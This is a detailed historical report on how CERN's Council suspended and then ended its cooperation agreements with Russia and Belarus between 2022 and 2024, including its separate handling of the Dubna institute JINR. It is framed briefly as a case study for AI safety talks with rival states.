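# How Western scientific institutions cut ties with Russian institutions after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and what this suggests for AI safety engagement with rivals

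## Scientific ties between Russia and the West before the invasion

On 24 February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In the weeks that followed, Western laboratories, research funders and universities suspended much of their cooperation with Russian institutions, and some later ended it altogether. Most said they would stay in contact with individual Russian scientists. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, took almost three years to complete its break and published its main resolutions during that time, so much of what outsiders know about the subject comes from CERN.

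### CERN and its dealings with non-members

Twelve states signed CERN's convention in 1953, and it entered into force a year later. CERN's main machine is now the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the world's most powerful particle accelerator. The founders ruled out military research with a clause stating that CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". The CERN Council quoted this clause in *Two Hundred and Sixth Session of the Council* (2022) when it condemned the invasion.

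At the end of 2020, CERN had 2,635 staff and 11,399 "users", scientists who come to build and run experiments but mostly belong to universities and institutes elsewhere. Users come to CERN through their affiliation, the institution that employs or formally sponsors them, and their nationality matters only indirectly. For example, a Russian citizen with a post at a Hamburg institution would come as a user from that institution.

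CERN's member states govern the laboratory through the CERN Council. Each state has two delegates, one for its government and one for its scientists, but only one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, although, according to CERN's *Our Governance*, the Council tries to get as close to unanimity as it can. Some need a larger majority. Under rules the CERN Council (2023) adopted, for instance, a state or organisation can become an observer only if two-thirds of all member states agree, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. CERN had 23 member states at the time of the invasion. CERN's *Our Member States* now lists 25, after Estonia and Slovenia joined.

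Russia has never been a member state of CERN. It applied in 2012 for associate membership, a junior status without a vote, but had withdrawn the application by March 2018. Ukraine became an associate member in 2016. Russia's formal links to CERN were its observer status and a set of agreements.

Observer status at CERN lets a non-member attend Council meetings without voting. CERN has usually given it to states that paid for a significant part of its infrastructure. Unlike other observers, Russia, Japan and the United States could also attend restricted sessions about the LHC. Physicists do not need observer status to run experiments, so suspending it would not by itself have forced any of them to leave.

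Joint research at CERN depended on formal agreements. An International Cooperation Agreement (ICA) is a framework treaty that sets the general legal terms between CERN and a non-member state or international organisation. Protocols and addenda to the ICA cover particular projects, and in separate memoranda of understanding, institutes and their funding agencies promise money, equipment and upkeep for an experiment. An ICA normally runs for five years and then renews automatically for another five unless one side gives written notice at least six months beforehand, according to Research Professional News' *Cooperation agreements will not be renewed after 2024 expiry*. The CERN Council could therefore either suspend cooperation and leave the agreement in force, or terminate the agreement, after which the two sides would have to negotiate a new one.

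### The institute in Dubna

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) is an intergovernmental physics laboratory in Dubna, about 130 km north of Moscow. Russia provides most of its budget. Eleven socialist states signed its founding agreement on 26 March 1956, and the Soviet government handed over two existing institutes to get it started.

*Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World*, by the historians Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto, traces the idea for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research to a November 1955 memorandum by Boris Vannikov, a deputy minister in the Soviet ministry responsible for atomic weapons and energy. Vannikov believed that the United States was behind CERN, and doubted that paying for its equipment would guarantee the communist countries access if relations worsened. (Russian institutes that had helped pay for the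 LHC faced roughly this problem in 2024.) His ministry proposed a separate eastern laboratory, which could then sign an exchange agreement with CERN. The founders dropped "Eastern" from the new institute's name to make it easier for other countries to join.

By 2024 JINR had 16 member countries, mostly in eastern Europe and Asia, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). JINR has its own agreement with CERN, separate from Russia's, and members of the CERN Council later disagreed over whether it is really an international body or a Russian one.

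### From exchange visits to the LHC

Soviet and CERN physicists probably first met at the Atoms for Peace conference in Geneva in 1955. Two years later somebody suggested exchange visits between CERN and the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, but little happened until 1959, when CERN's member states approved the idea on condition that the visits were reciprocal. Three JINR physicists arrived in the summer of 1960 and stayed for six months. CERN's *Russian Federation*, a summary of relations with the country, dates the first individual contacts to 1964, but the laboratory's own archives show earlier ones.

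CERN made its first formal agreement with a Soviet institute in 1967. The Institute for High Energy Physics at Protvino was about to switch on the most powerful accelerator in the world, and western physicists wanted to use it. In return, CERN supplied equipment and know-how, including the system that extracts the beam from the ring. Mixed teams built and tested the apparatus together. Because the West restricted sales of technology to the Soviet bloc, CERN's managers had to obtain export licences for components from half a dozen countries. The European governments agreed, but the United States blocked a laser and some similar items. Hof and colleagues compare the arrangement to a pumped water system because physicists and officials had to work constantly to keep it going.

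By the mid-1970s CERN was building the more attractive machine, and a 1975 protocol gave Soviet teams access to it. Russia became an observer in 1991, the year the Soviet Union collapsed, and signed a new cooperation agreement in 1993. A 1996 protocol set out the first Russian contributions to the LHC accelerator, and a 2002 extension added more. In 2006 Russia also agreed to help maintain the four large LHC experiments. For one detector, Russia supplied metal made by melting down more than a million brass shell casings from the Soviet Navy's Second World War stocks.

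The last International Cooperation Agreement between CERN and Russia took effect on 1 December 2019. Shortly before the invasion, about 1,000 scientists from a few dozen institutes in Russia worked at CERN, and several hundred of them belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR).

Germany's ties with Russia were spread across many institutions. The German Rectors' Conference (HRK), which represents the country's universities, keeps a register of international partnerships. HRK's *Consequences for German-Russian Higher Education Cooperation* counts 970 partnerships between 214 German universities and 279 Russian partners, 33 of which were not universities. This is an average of four or five per German university. A register of this kind cannot show how many partnerships were active, and some may have existed mainly on paper. CERN's cooperation with Russia depended on one framework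 agreement that a single body could end, whereas ending the German partnerships required hundreds of institutions to act separately or someone to instruct them to.

### Why the break was a departure

CERN had kept up its Soviet contacts through earlier invasions. When Warsaw Pact troops entered Czechoslovakia in August 1968, physicists in the West questioned whether the exchanges should continue, but they did. CERN staff questioned the programme again in the 1970s because the Soviet authorities had imprisoned the physicist and human rights activist Yuri Orlov. The exchange continued after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and in 1983 it added five more Soviet institutions, including Moscow State University.

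Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014 offers a more recent and perhaps more telling precedent. JINR's *Observer Status* (2014) reports that the CERN Council voted unanimously that September to exchange observer status with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR). Six months later, a CERN spokesman told the Russian state news agency TASS that political tensions had no impact on cooperation among scientists (*CERN nuclear research centre says optimistic about Russia becoming associate member*, 2015).

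The ties were subject to politics, and survived in part because CERN's member governments wanted them to. In 1974 CERN's managers put off renewing their Soviet agreements until they knew the outcome of the East-West negotiations that led to the Helsinki summit, because they expected it to determine how much cooperation those governments would allow.

Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting American scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successor states, told Physics Today that the Cold War comparison fails because "it's a hot war." That can't be the whole explanation, since Afghanistan was a hot war too. Sher did not mention that Ukraine belonged to CERN and that Ukrainian physicists were working on the same experiments as Russian ones, which may matter as much. Czechoslovakia did not belong to CERN when it was invaded in 1968, and neither did Afghanistan in 1979.

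CERN had broken with a country once before. On 30 May 1992 the UN Security Council's *Resolution 757 (1992)* imposed an embargo on the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro) that included scientific cooperation. Eleven days later CERN's director-general, Carlo Rubbia, told the Yugoslav authorities that CERN would comply. According to a press statement (CERN, 1993), the laboratory shut down computer links, halted shipments of scientific material and stopped applying two cooperation agreements. In January 1993 thirteen people with Serbian passports still had access to the site. The embargo covered people who represented the Yugoslav state or whom it officially sponsored, and CERN judged that this applied to eight of the thirteen. The last four had to leave by 28 February 1993. Some accounts therefore date the episode to 1992, the year of the decision, and others to 1993, the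 year of the final departures.

Critics of the break with Russia emphasize this case. In *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*, Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025), writing for the Science4Peace Forum, a group that opposes excluding scientists from international projects, argue that the 2022 measures were the first sanctions on scientists without a Security Council mandate. The record supports this claim for CERN, but they give far too little evidence to extend it to science in general. There was no Security Council mandate in 2022, though Hof and colleagues mistakenly mention "UN sanctions" in passing. The CERN Council cited a General Assembly resolution condemning the invasion, which all 23 CERN member states had supported but which did not oblige anyone to stop cooperating.

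The contrast is a little weaker than the critics suggest. CERN noted in 1993 that the embargo was not addressed to it directly and that it was complying anyway, so it had some choice then too. And because Russia and the other four permanent members of the Security Council have vetoes, a rule that CERN may act only on the Council's instructions would in practice exempt them, however they behaved.

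### Two responses from Russia

On the day of the invasion, a group of Russian scientists and science journalists published an open letter against it (T-invariant, *Open letter of Russian scientists and science journalists against the war*, 2022). They placed responsibility for the war entirely on Russia and called for an immediate halt to military operations. They also wrote that Russia had "doomed itself to international isolation" and that their research would be unthinkable without the trust of colleagues abroad.

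The astrophysicist Boris Stern, who edits the science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*, was one of the letter's organisers. In *The war against Ukraine is unjust and senseless*, he recalled about 2,000 signatures on the first day and more than 8,000 within weeks. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) gives a later total of over 8,500. The signatories included 32 full members of the Russian Academy of Sciences. From a random sample, Stern estimated that about 80 per cent of those who gave an address lived in Russia, where signing was risky. Many institute directors warned their staff not to sign, and parliament soon passed a law against "fake news" about the army. After that law, about 15 people withdrew their names, while dozens of others added theirs. The signatures don't measure opinion among Russian scientists as a whole, since the letter spread mainly through social media and mass emails, and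 Stern thought it hardly possible to measure what share supported the war.

A separate letter from almost 200 Russian researchers working on CERN experiments was more cautious. They called for an end to the conflict through diplomacy and negotiation, according to the summary in CERN Courier's *Council responds to Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (2022).

The heads of Russia's universities supported the invasion in two statements. On 2 March, the council of the Russian Union of Rectors (2022) adopted a statement that described the invasion as a "difficult but forced decision" by President Putin. The rest of the statement was mostly about practical matters, and in it the council urged universities not to break their international ties. Two days later the union published a much stronger text. ICA-Europe's *Support by the Russian Union of Rectors (RUR) for the Russian Invasion* includes a machine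 translation of it into English. The rectors repeated the official aim of the "demilitarization and denazification" of Ukraine and said it was very important to support the army and the president. They also said that instilling patriotism in the young was one of their main duties, and called universities "the backbone of the state".

The number of signatories depends on the date of the count. Times Higher Education's *Russian rectors’ union echoes Kremlin propaganda on Ukraine* reported more than 180, Stern found about 200 and noticed that the list differed between versions, and a later tally reached 304. The rectors of Moscow State University and Saint Petersburg State University were among them. Rik van de Walle, the rector of Ghent University, said he could not believe that all the signatories meant it, but he thought cooperation with their universities would have to stop anyway.

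Western institutions drew on both the anti-war letter and the rectors' statement. The European University Association suspended 14 Russian members whose leaders had backed the rectors' statement, and in the same announcement acknowledged the many Russian academics who had spoken out at great personal risk. The CERN Council likewise noted on 8 March that numerous Russian scientists at CERN rejected the invasion, and on 25 March it condemned the Russian institutes that had expressed support for the invasion. Because the anti-war letter's signatories had signed as individuals and the rectors as heads of institutions, it was easier to defend cutting off the institutions while staying in touch with the individuals, even though many of the individuals worked for those institutions.

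### Timeline

- **1967:** CERN signs its first agreement with a Soviet institute, at Protvino.
- **1 December 2019:** The last ICA between CERN and Russia enters into force.
- **24 February 2022:** Russia invades Ukraine, and Russian scientists publish their anti-war letter.
- **4 March 2022:** The Russian Union of Rectors backs the war. The European Commission suspends research cooperation with Russia.
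- **8 March 2022:** The CERN Council suspends Russia's observer status and rules out new collaborations with Russian institutions.
- **25 March 2022:** The Council suspends JINR's observer status and rules out new collaborations with it.
- **15 December 2023:** The Council decides to terminate the agreements with Russia and Belarus in the following year.
- **20 June 2024:** The Council leaves the agreement with JINR in force.
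- **27 June 2024:** CERN's agreement with Belarus ends.
- **30 November 2024:** CERN's agreement with Russia ends.

The case is worth studying for people who plan AI safety talks with rival states. Institutions that had long defended contact across political divides had to decide quickly and publicly which kinds of contact to stop and which to keep.

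## How CERN ended its agreements with Russia and Belarus

CERN's Council condemned the invasion and suspended Russia's observer status within two weeks, but it left the more important International Cooperation Agreement (ICA) with Russia in force until 30 November 2024, two years and nine months into the war.

CERN published the 2022 resolutions in full, along with summaries of the Council's sessions, and these show most of what stopped and when. They contain no vote counts and little of the argument, because the Council dealt with Russia in private. The main source for the votes and the argument is The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024). Its reporter spoke to more than a dozen people who knew about the decision, and all except some scientists asked for anonymity. The reporter clearly regrets the outcome and gets a couple of details wrong, so CERN's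 documents are more reliable where the two disagree.

### The first measures, March 2022

The Council held an extraordinary session on 8 March 2022, twelve days after the invasion. In its resolution (CERN 2022), it suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russia and its institutions, both "until further notice". It also promised to support Ukrainian scientists and to take further measures if needed. Existing collaborations continued, with the ICA still in force and teams from Russian institutes still working on the experiments. The Council deplored Belarus's part in the invasion but did not yet take measures against it.

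Most of the resolution gives the Council's reasons. The Council recalled that CERN's founders had set it up after the Second World War to bring nations together for peaceful science, and that its values rest on collaboration across borders "as a driver for peace". It wrote that aggression by one country against another runs against those values. It also said the invasion violated Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which forbids states to use force against each other. Finally, it noted that Ukraine was an associate member whose scientists worked on many of CERN's experiments.

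The Council cited the convention's clause against military work, but that clause restricts only what CERN itself may do. The Council did not accuse any Russian institute of doing military work at CERN or of taking useful technology home.

In its statement of 25 March, the Council presented its decisions as an expression of solidarity with the Ukrainian people and of commitment to "science for peace". Fabiola Gianotti, CERN's director-general, passed the statement on to staff in *CERN's response to the invasion of Ukraine*. The Council did not write that its measures would put pressure on Moscow or shorten the war. If it had been trying to change Russia's behaviour, it could have named the change that would end the measures, but it promised only to monitor the situation.

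The second round came on 25 March. CERN's *Two Hundred and Seventh Session of the Council* (2022) mentions "extensive discussion and a series of votes", which suggests that the delegates disagreed about how far to go. By then CERN's management had already halted all exchanges of money, materials and personnel with Russia and Belarus, in both directions. The Council did not order this halt, as some summaries imply. In the resolution, published by CERN (2022), it welcomed what the managers had done and added three measures of its own, this time covering Belarus as well:

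- CERN scientists stopped sitting on the scientific committees of Russian and Belarusian institutes, and scientists from those institutes stopped sitting on CERN's.
- CERN suspended or cancelled all events it had arranged jointly with them.
- CERN stopped giving contracts of association to anyone new from those institutes.

The halt in exchanges of personnel did not send anyone home. Visiting scientists who already had a contract of association, which made them associated members of CERN's personnel, could stay. Meduza reports that Russian scientists who held CERN passes in the spring and summer of 2022 could go on working there until the end of November 2024. The stop on new contracts probably mattered more in the long run, because Russian institutes could no longer replace people who left or send new doctoral students. One Russian physicist told T-invariant, the outlet whose article Meduza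 republished, that he and his colleagues had spent a couple of years asking CERN's managers to admit younger people, without success.

### Why the Council waited for the agreements to expire

In March the Council had also promised to decide in June whether to suspend the agreements, including the memoranda of understanding under which Russian institutes took part in the experiments. Suspension would have stopped most of the remaining work at once. The Council asked the managers for an action plan, and Gianotti told staff that the managers would look for the scenario "least disruptive to individuals and CERN's scientific activities".

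On 16 June 2022 the CERN Council declared that it "intends to terminate" the agreement with Russia when it expired (CERN, *Decision-Making in Respect of Renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement*, 2022). CERN (2022) published a matching resolution on Belarus. All the measures from March stayed in place, and existing work continued.

The choice makes sense only given the agreements' renewal terms. Under Article 8.3, the agreement with Russia had the usual five-year term and renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' notice. It had entered into force on 1 December 2019, so the first term ended on 30 November 2024 and notice was due by about 1 June 2024. Without notice, the agreement would run until the end of November 2029.

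Article 10 of the agreement with Belarus worked the same way. That agreement dated from 1994, so by 2022 it must have renewed automatically five times, most recently in June 2019. Its term ended on 27 June 2024, and notice was due in the last days of December 2023.

In June 2022, the CERN Council declared that it intended to end its agreements with Russia and Belarus, but both would still renew automatically unless the Council voted again before the deadlines to terminate them. In *News from CERN's Council*, Director-General Gianotti described the decision as "leaving the door ajar" in case conditions allowed cooperation to continue.

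Waiting for the agreements to expire also gave people time to prepare. Scientists from Russian institutes had almost two and a half years' warning, and those from Belarusian institutes had two years. Gianotti told the staff that researchers could continue their work until the agreements expired and "plan for their future". The experiments had the same amount of time to find other people to do the Russian teams' jobs.

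The delay meant that Russian institutes remained CERN's partners through more than two further years of war, while Ukrainian physicists at the laboratory were calling for an immediate break. In June 2022 the Council could have suspended the agreements immediately and lifted the suspension later with a single decision. Instead, it announced that it would end them at a later date, a step that would be hard to undo. It may have expected the war to be over before it had to make a final choice. Diplomats told The Geneva Observer that most people involved expected a short war when international bodies in Geneva adopted their first sanctions.

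Between March 2022 and November 2024, CERN's cooperation with Russian institutes shrank but did not stop. Press accounts often merge the steps in this reduction. The resolutions don't support The Geneva Observer's account that the Council suspended all cooperation with Russia in March 2022, or Meduza's description of the June decision as a "complete halt".

At the same June session, the Council waived what Ukraine still owed CERN for 2022, and the member states paid more to make up the difference, according to CERN's *Solidarity with Ukraine*.

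### The postponement of October 2023

In the summer of 2023 the war was still going on and the deadline for Belarus was approaching. CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Thirteenth Session of the Council* (2023) records that the Council's president, Eliezer Rabinovici, called an informal meeting of the delegations on 29 August to discuss the agreements. The Geneva Observer reports that the delegates had asked CERN's managers for facts and received a confidential table of the scientists involved that August. In it the managers classed 55 people as "mission critical" for running the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) and counted about 100 potential "security problems". Two of the newspaper's sources confirmed the second figure but would not explain what it meant, so few conclusions can be drawn from it.

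According to The Geneva Observer, the Council on 6 October postponed the decision until its last meeting of the year, mainly because of what it would mean for the people affected. CERN's own papers fit this account. On 23 October, Joachim Mnich, CERN's director for research and computing, told the agencies that fund the LHC experiments to expect a Council decision on Russia and Belarus in December (Mnich, 2023, *CERN Status and News*). His main discussion points for the meeting with the agencies included how to compensate for the contributions of Russian and Belarusian institutes. CERN's managers were therefore already working out who would pay to replace those contributions two months before the Council formally decided to end the agreements.

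The December meeting fell less than two weeks before the deadline for giving notice to Belarus. The Geneva Observer writes that it fell just before Russia's deadline, but the Council could have left Russia until its spring 2024 session and still given notice in time. Because the Council decided both cases together, Russia received the final decision eleven and a half months before its agreement ended, though the agreement required only six months' notice.

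### The vote of 15 December 2023

According to the official summary, CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Fourteenth Session of the Council* (2023), the Council terminated the agreement with Belarus effective 27 June 2024 and the agreement with Russia effective 30 November 2024, together with all their protocols and addenda. On the same dates it also ended every other agreement and memorandum that allowed the two countries and "national institutes" to take part in CERN's research. This wording did not cover the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, which has its own agreement.

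CERN does not publish how its members vote. The Geneva Observer reports that the Council held a secret ballot requiring a two-thirds majority, and that 17 members voted to end the agreements. Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. Later articles, including Meduza's, take this list from The Geneva Observer, so they do not confirm it independently. The newspaper also gives a single count for the two resolutions, so the vote on Belarus may have been slightly different.

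The figures are at least consistent. The June 2022 resolutions needed two-thirds of all member states, and the same rule very probably applied in December 2023, when the proposal would have needed 16 of 23 votes. The 17 votes in favour and six abstentions account for all 23 states, so none voted against.

The Geneva Observer calls this majority "overwhelming". No state voted against the proposal, but it cleared the threshold by only one vote. If two of the 17 states in favour had abstained, it would have failed with 15 votes in favour and none against. The agreement with Belarus would then have renewed automatically the following June unless the Council reached the threshold within two weeks. Governments that wanted to keep the agreements could have blocked the proposal by abstaining, without defending Russia in the meeting or voting in its favour. This would have taken eight abstentions,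 and there were six.

CERN's rules thus favoured continuity in two ways, because the agreements renewed by default and ending them took a large majority. The lesser measures were easier to pass. On 25 March 2022 the Council needed only a simple majority of the states present and voting, not counting abstentions. If six of the 23 states had abstained, nine votes would have been enough.

CERN (2023) announced the result the same day. It gave "the ongoing military invasion of Ukraine" as the context and said that all relations with Russian and Belarusian institutions would end on the two dates, but that relations with Russian and Belarusian scientists "otherwise affiliated with CERN" would continue.

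The resolution on Russia contains a sentence to the same effect, quoted in World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024). Under it, the measures apply to CERN's dealings with Russian and Belarusian institutes but do not affect its relations with Russian scientists "affiliated with other institutes". This sentence is the legal basis for CERN's claim that it cut off institutions and not people. Because access depends on affiliation, a Russian physicist with a job in Hamburg could stay at CERN whatever they thought of the war, while a colleague at a Moscow institute had to leave even if they had signed the open letter against it. The rule is simple to apply, and CERN doesn't have to judge anyone's opinions. But it protects scientists only from exclusion because of their nationality, so they can still be excluded because of where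 they work.

### Who shaped the decision

National governments seem to have had the most influence. Many of the Council's delegates work for their country's science ministry, and Council members who declined to comment to The Geneva Observer often hinted that they would vote as their governments instructed. A Geneva-based ambassador who was not on the Council said that "the real discussions happened at the government and ministry levels". John Ellis, a theoretical physicist who worked at CERN for 38 years and opposed the decision, told the newspaper he thought the British position had come from the very top of the government. Many member states, led by Germany, had cut scientific ties at home by March 2022, so a vote to keep CERN's agreements would have contradicted their own policy.

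Ukrainian physicists pressed for the break from the start. Ukraine has no vote in the Council, but its scientists could make their case to colleagues at CERN in person. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on the ATLAS experiment for the French research agency CNRS, told Physics Today (2024) that the discussion at CERN had been about whether to keep cooperating with institutes that "support the war and work on military and dual-use projects" (dual-use projects have both civilian and military uses). Her argument went further than the 2022 resolutions, in which the Council condemned the institutes' statements of support for the invasion but did not mention the kind of research they did.

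The Geneva Observer credits Ukrainian physicists and Ukraine's allies with the measures of March 2022. It is hard to tell how much the physicists added, since most of the governments were already moving in the same direction. They may have mattered more in keeping the question before the Council over the following 18 months, when it could have let the matter drop by doing nothing.

Other scientists lobbied too. On 17 November 2023 Koel and Abakevičienė (2023) wrote to the delegates of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on behalf of the CERN Baltic Group, which represents 14 universities and institutes. The group had agreed by consensus that renewing the agreements could harm its members' participation in CERN. None of the three countries had a vote at the time, so they asked the delegates to raise the point in meetings and informal discussions. Their letter is evidence against The Geneva Observer's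 account, which put scientists on one side and governments on the other. Physics Today also found mixed opinions among CERN researchers.

The opponents included the Science4Peace Forum and several prominent physicists. A well-known European scientist, speaking anonymously, complained to The Geneva Observer that "our arguments were just not heard". When the reporter put the scientists' case to a member of the Council, the member called the idea that science could stand apart from politics a "red herring" and asked whether the reporter had seen the film *Oppenheimer*.

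CERN's managers had no vote either, but they influenced the break, mostly how and when it would happen. They stopped the exchanges of money and people before the Council asked them to, drew up the action plan, and supplied figures before the October postponement. They told the delegates that the LHC relied on 55 of the scientists, which was also a warning that a sudden break would damage CERN, but this did not change the direction of the vote. One participant told The Geneva Observer that by September 2023 "all that was left was discussing how best to mitigate the consequences".

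A senior Western diplomat was harsher, telling the newspaper that the consequences "were not fully analyzed" and that "it was sanction first and ask questions second". That may be fair to the first two weeks of March 2022, but it fits later events poorly. On 25 March the Council put off the decision about the agreements to study the consequences, and it postponed the decision again in October 2023.

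### How the agreements ended in 2024

Three days after the vote, CERN told participants from Russian institutes by letter that any contract running beyond 30 November 2024 would end automatically on that date. In the letter, which T-invariant obtained, CERN acknowledged that this might significantly affect some of them and their families, and offered help from its user support office.

Work continued in the meantime, but more and more of it consisted of handing tasks over to others. Pavel Logachev directs the Institute of Nuclear Physics in Siberia, which took part in CERN's research. He told the Russian state news agency TASS in 2024 that six of his researchers would stay at CERN until the agreement ended. A spokesperson for the institute said it was passing its tasks to colleagues from CERN's member states and expected to finish by November. At ATLAS, too, scientists transferred jobs and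 know-how from Russian teams to other institutions, according to Physics Today. Mnich thought most of these transfers had succeeded, but said there might be "exceptions where science will suffer".

CERN's agreement with Belarus ended first, on 27 June 2024. Its end affected about a dozen researchers, according to Swissinfo's *CERN to expel 500 Russian scientists from November 30*. The agreement with Russia ended five months later, affecting about 500. CERN's agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna remained in force, so JINR scientists who were already involved with CERN could continue.

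CERN dates the end of the agreement to 30 November 2024, its last day in force, while Russian documents give the next day, 1 December.

### Moscow's response

Russia could not argue its case in the Council because it had never been a member and had lost the right to attend. A few weeks before the vote, its mission in Geneva told The Geneva Observer only that Russian groups were still taking part in CERN's experiments and fulfilling "all their obligations". The newspaper took this as a reminder that Russia had helped pay for the LHC.

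After the vote, Russia's Foreign Ministry protested, mostly in general terms. Its spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable", World Nuclear News reports, and said it went against the spirit of scientific cooperation. She said foreign researchers and companies who wanted to work with Russia were victims of an "aggressive campaign".

The states that abstained got little credit from Moscow. When The Geneva Observer asked the Russian mission about Switzerland's abstention, a spokesperson replied that neutrality "implies not joining the sanctions policy". Switzerland had adopted the EU's sanctions, which evidently mattered more to Moscow than the Swiss abstention at CERN.

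Mikhail Kovalchuk, president of the Kurchatov Institute, a large state research centre, responded very differently from the ministry. On 20 March 2024 he called the break "basically a gift", because it would bring back specialists whom Russia had trained. He said that most of the Russians at CERN were his institute's employees. In September he told Putin, with whom he has close ties, that their return would lead to a "technological breakthrough". A physicist who leads a group at ATLAS told T-invariant that Kovalchuk talked this way only to please Putin. Whatever his motive, an influential Russian official had publicly welcomed the break. The Council had not claimed that it would put pressure on Russia.

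According to TASS's *Russia-CERN cooperation agreement terminated on December 1* (2024), Russia's Foreign Ministry posted a notice on the government's legal information website on 18 December 2024 that the cooperation agreement with CERN was no longer in force. The notice also covered the agreement's protocol. Both had been signed in Geneva on 16 April 2019.

### After the agreements ended

Judging from CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-Fifth Session of the Council* (2025), the Council did not discuss Russia or Belarus at its last session of 2025. It did approve CERN joining an international coalition that supports science and research in Ukraine.

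At the same session the Council approved new cooperation agreements with Oman and with Indonesia's national research agency. Russia and Belarus would also need new agreements to return. Until December 2023, cooperation would have continued unless the Council acted, but now it can resume only if the Council and the government concerned both agree.

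## Why CERN kept its agreement with the institute in Dubna

The CERN Council decided in December 2023 to end its agreements with Russia and Belarus, but it still had to settle whether the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna counted as a Russian institution. A group of governments founded the institute by treaty and still governs it, but Russia supplies most of its money and staff. In June 2024 most member states reportedly voted to end CERN's agreement with JINR too, but they were three votes short of the two-thirds majority needed, so the agreement renewed automatically.

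### What kind of institution JINR is

Under its founding agreement, JINR is an international research organisation with legal personality, so it can make contracts in its own name. In its Charter, JINR (1999) asserts the right to enter into international agreements and to have observers at other organisations, and permits only peaceful uses of its results. It has the same legal status in Russia as CERN does in France and Switzerland, according to CERN Courier's *JINR-Russia agreement is ratified*. Each member government has one representative on JINR's governing committee, so Russia has one seat, as do Mongolia and Cuba.

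*Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (Hryn'ova, 2026) counts 15 member states of JINR, the institute in Dubna. Two memberships are on hold, North Korea's since 2015 because of UN sanctions and Slovakia's since 2023 because of the invasion. The Czech Republic, Poland and Moldova have left. Three CERN members, Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia, also belong to JINR, which lists four others, Germany, Hungary, Italy and Serbia, as associate members. Seven of the 23 governments that would vote on JINR at CERN therefore had some formal connection to it.

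Critics of the link care more about who funds JINR and who works there. Tetiana Hryn'ova, the Ukrainian physicist on CERN's ATLAS experiment who wrote the 2026 study, told Physics Today in 2024 that nearly 80 per cent of JINR's budget and 93 per cent of its employees came from Russia. Her study cites JINR's annual report for 2023 for a staff of about 5,000 and a budget of almost $200 million, of which Russia paid over 80 per cent. It takes the 93 per cent figure, which refers to Russian citizens, from a 2024 article on the website Open Dubna. The CERN Council had already noted in its June 2022 resolution on JINR that the Russian government provided most of the institute's funding and had close ties to it.

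A third figure, the number of JINR's partners under sanctions, depends on whose sanctions are counted. In 2024 Hryn'ova counted at least 78 sanctioned Russian partners. For the 2026 study she compared JINR's research plans with OpenSanctions, a public database, and found at least 80 among 212 Russian partners. Ukraine had sanctioned 71 of them and the United States 35. The EU had sanctioned 20 and Switzerland 19, so the lists closest to CERN's legal setting each covered only about a tenth of the Russian partners.

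JINR's research plans are also an imprecise guide to who works with whom. The 2026 plan lists Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, among JINR's partners. Hryn'ova thinks most of the American institutions are listed because they and JINR take part in the same CERN experiments. Some of the Russian entries may reflect equally weak links.

CERN's spokesman, Arnaud Marsollier, defended the exception by saying that JINR is internationally organised, much like CERN (*Swissinfo's CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*). The two have similar treaties and governing committees, but no single state pays most of CERN's budget. Russia may have only one seat at JINR, but the institute could hardly operate without Russian money. JINR's only non-Russian director in 70 years was the Hungarian physicist Dezső Kiss, who served from 1989 to 1991.

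### The restrictions of 2022

On 25 March 2022 the Council adopted a separate resolution on JINR that largely repeated its measures against Russia, including the ban on new collaborations and the suspension of observer status. The Council also stopped using CERN's own observer rights in Dubna.

According to the Council's June 2022 summary, the resolution did not stop new contracts of association; only the resolution on Russia and Belarus did. That stop applied to people from institutions "in the Russian Federation", which could mean any institution located there or only those that belong to Russia. CERN now applies it to JINR as well. CERN's *FAQ for those affiliated to JINR* says that, because of the March 2022 resolutions, CERN cannot issue new contracts to the institute's staff.

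Two press reports suggest that CERN was less strict at first. T-invariant's *Window to the West* (June 2024) reported that scientists from Russia and Belarus were going to JINR to get new CERN passes. Later that year a physicist told The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, that CERN had made exceptions for people with JINR contracts but had since told staff orally that it would accept no "new faces". Neither outlet named a source, and the reports may refer mainly to people who already worked at CERN and had changed employers. If the reports are right, scientists could for a time use JINR to get around the measures against Russian institutes.

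In June 2022, the Council declared that it intended to end the agreement with Russia, but said only that it would "review" the one with JINR well before the deadline for giving notice. The JINR agreement dated from 2010 and ran for the usual five-year terms. The current term would end on 27 January 2025, so notice was due by late July 2024. The Council did not explain why it treated JINR differently, but it did mention the institute's intergovernmental status and the article of CERN's convention that provides for cooperation with such organisations.

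### The votes of 2024

The Council had two regular sessions left in 2024 before the deadline. According to T-invariant, it voted on JINR at the first, in March, but the proposal to end the agreement did not get a two-thirds majority, and Germany's abstention was decisive. CERN has never confirmed this. CERN Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Sixteenth Session of the Council* (2024), the published record of that session, has no item on JINR. In April, Mnich, CERN's research director, told the agencies that fund the experiments to expect a Council discussion of JINR in June. His statement is consistent with the question still being open, but it does not show that the Council had already voted.

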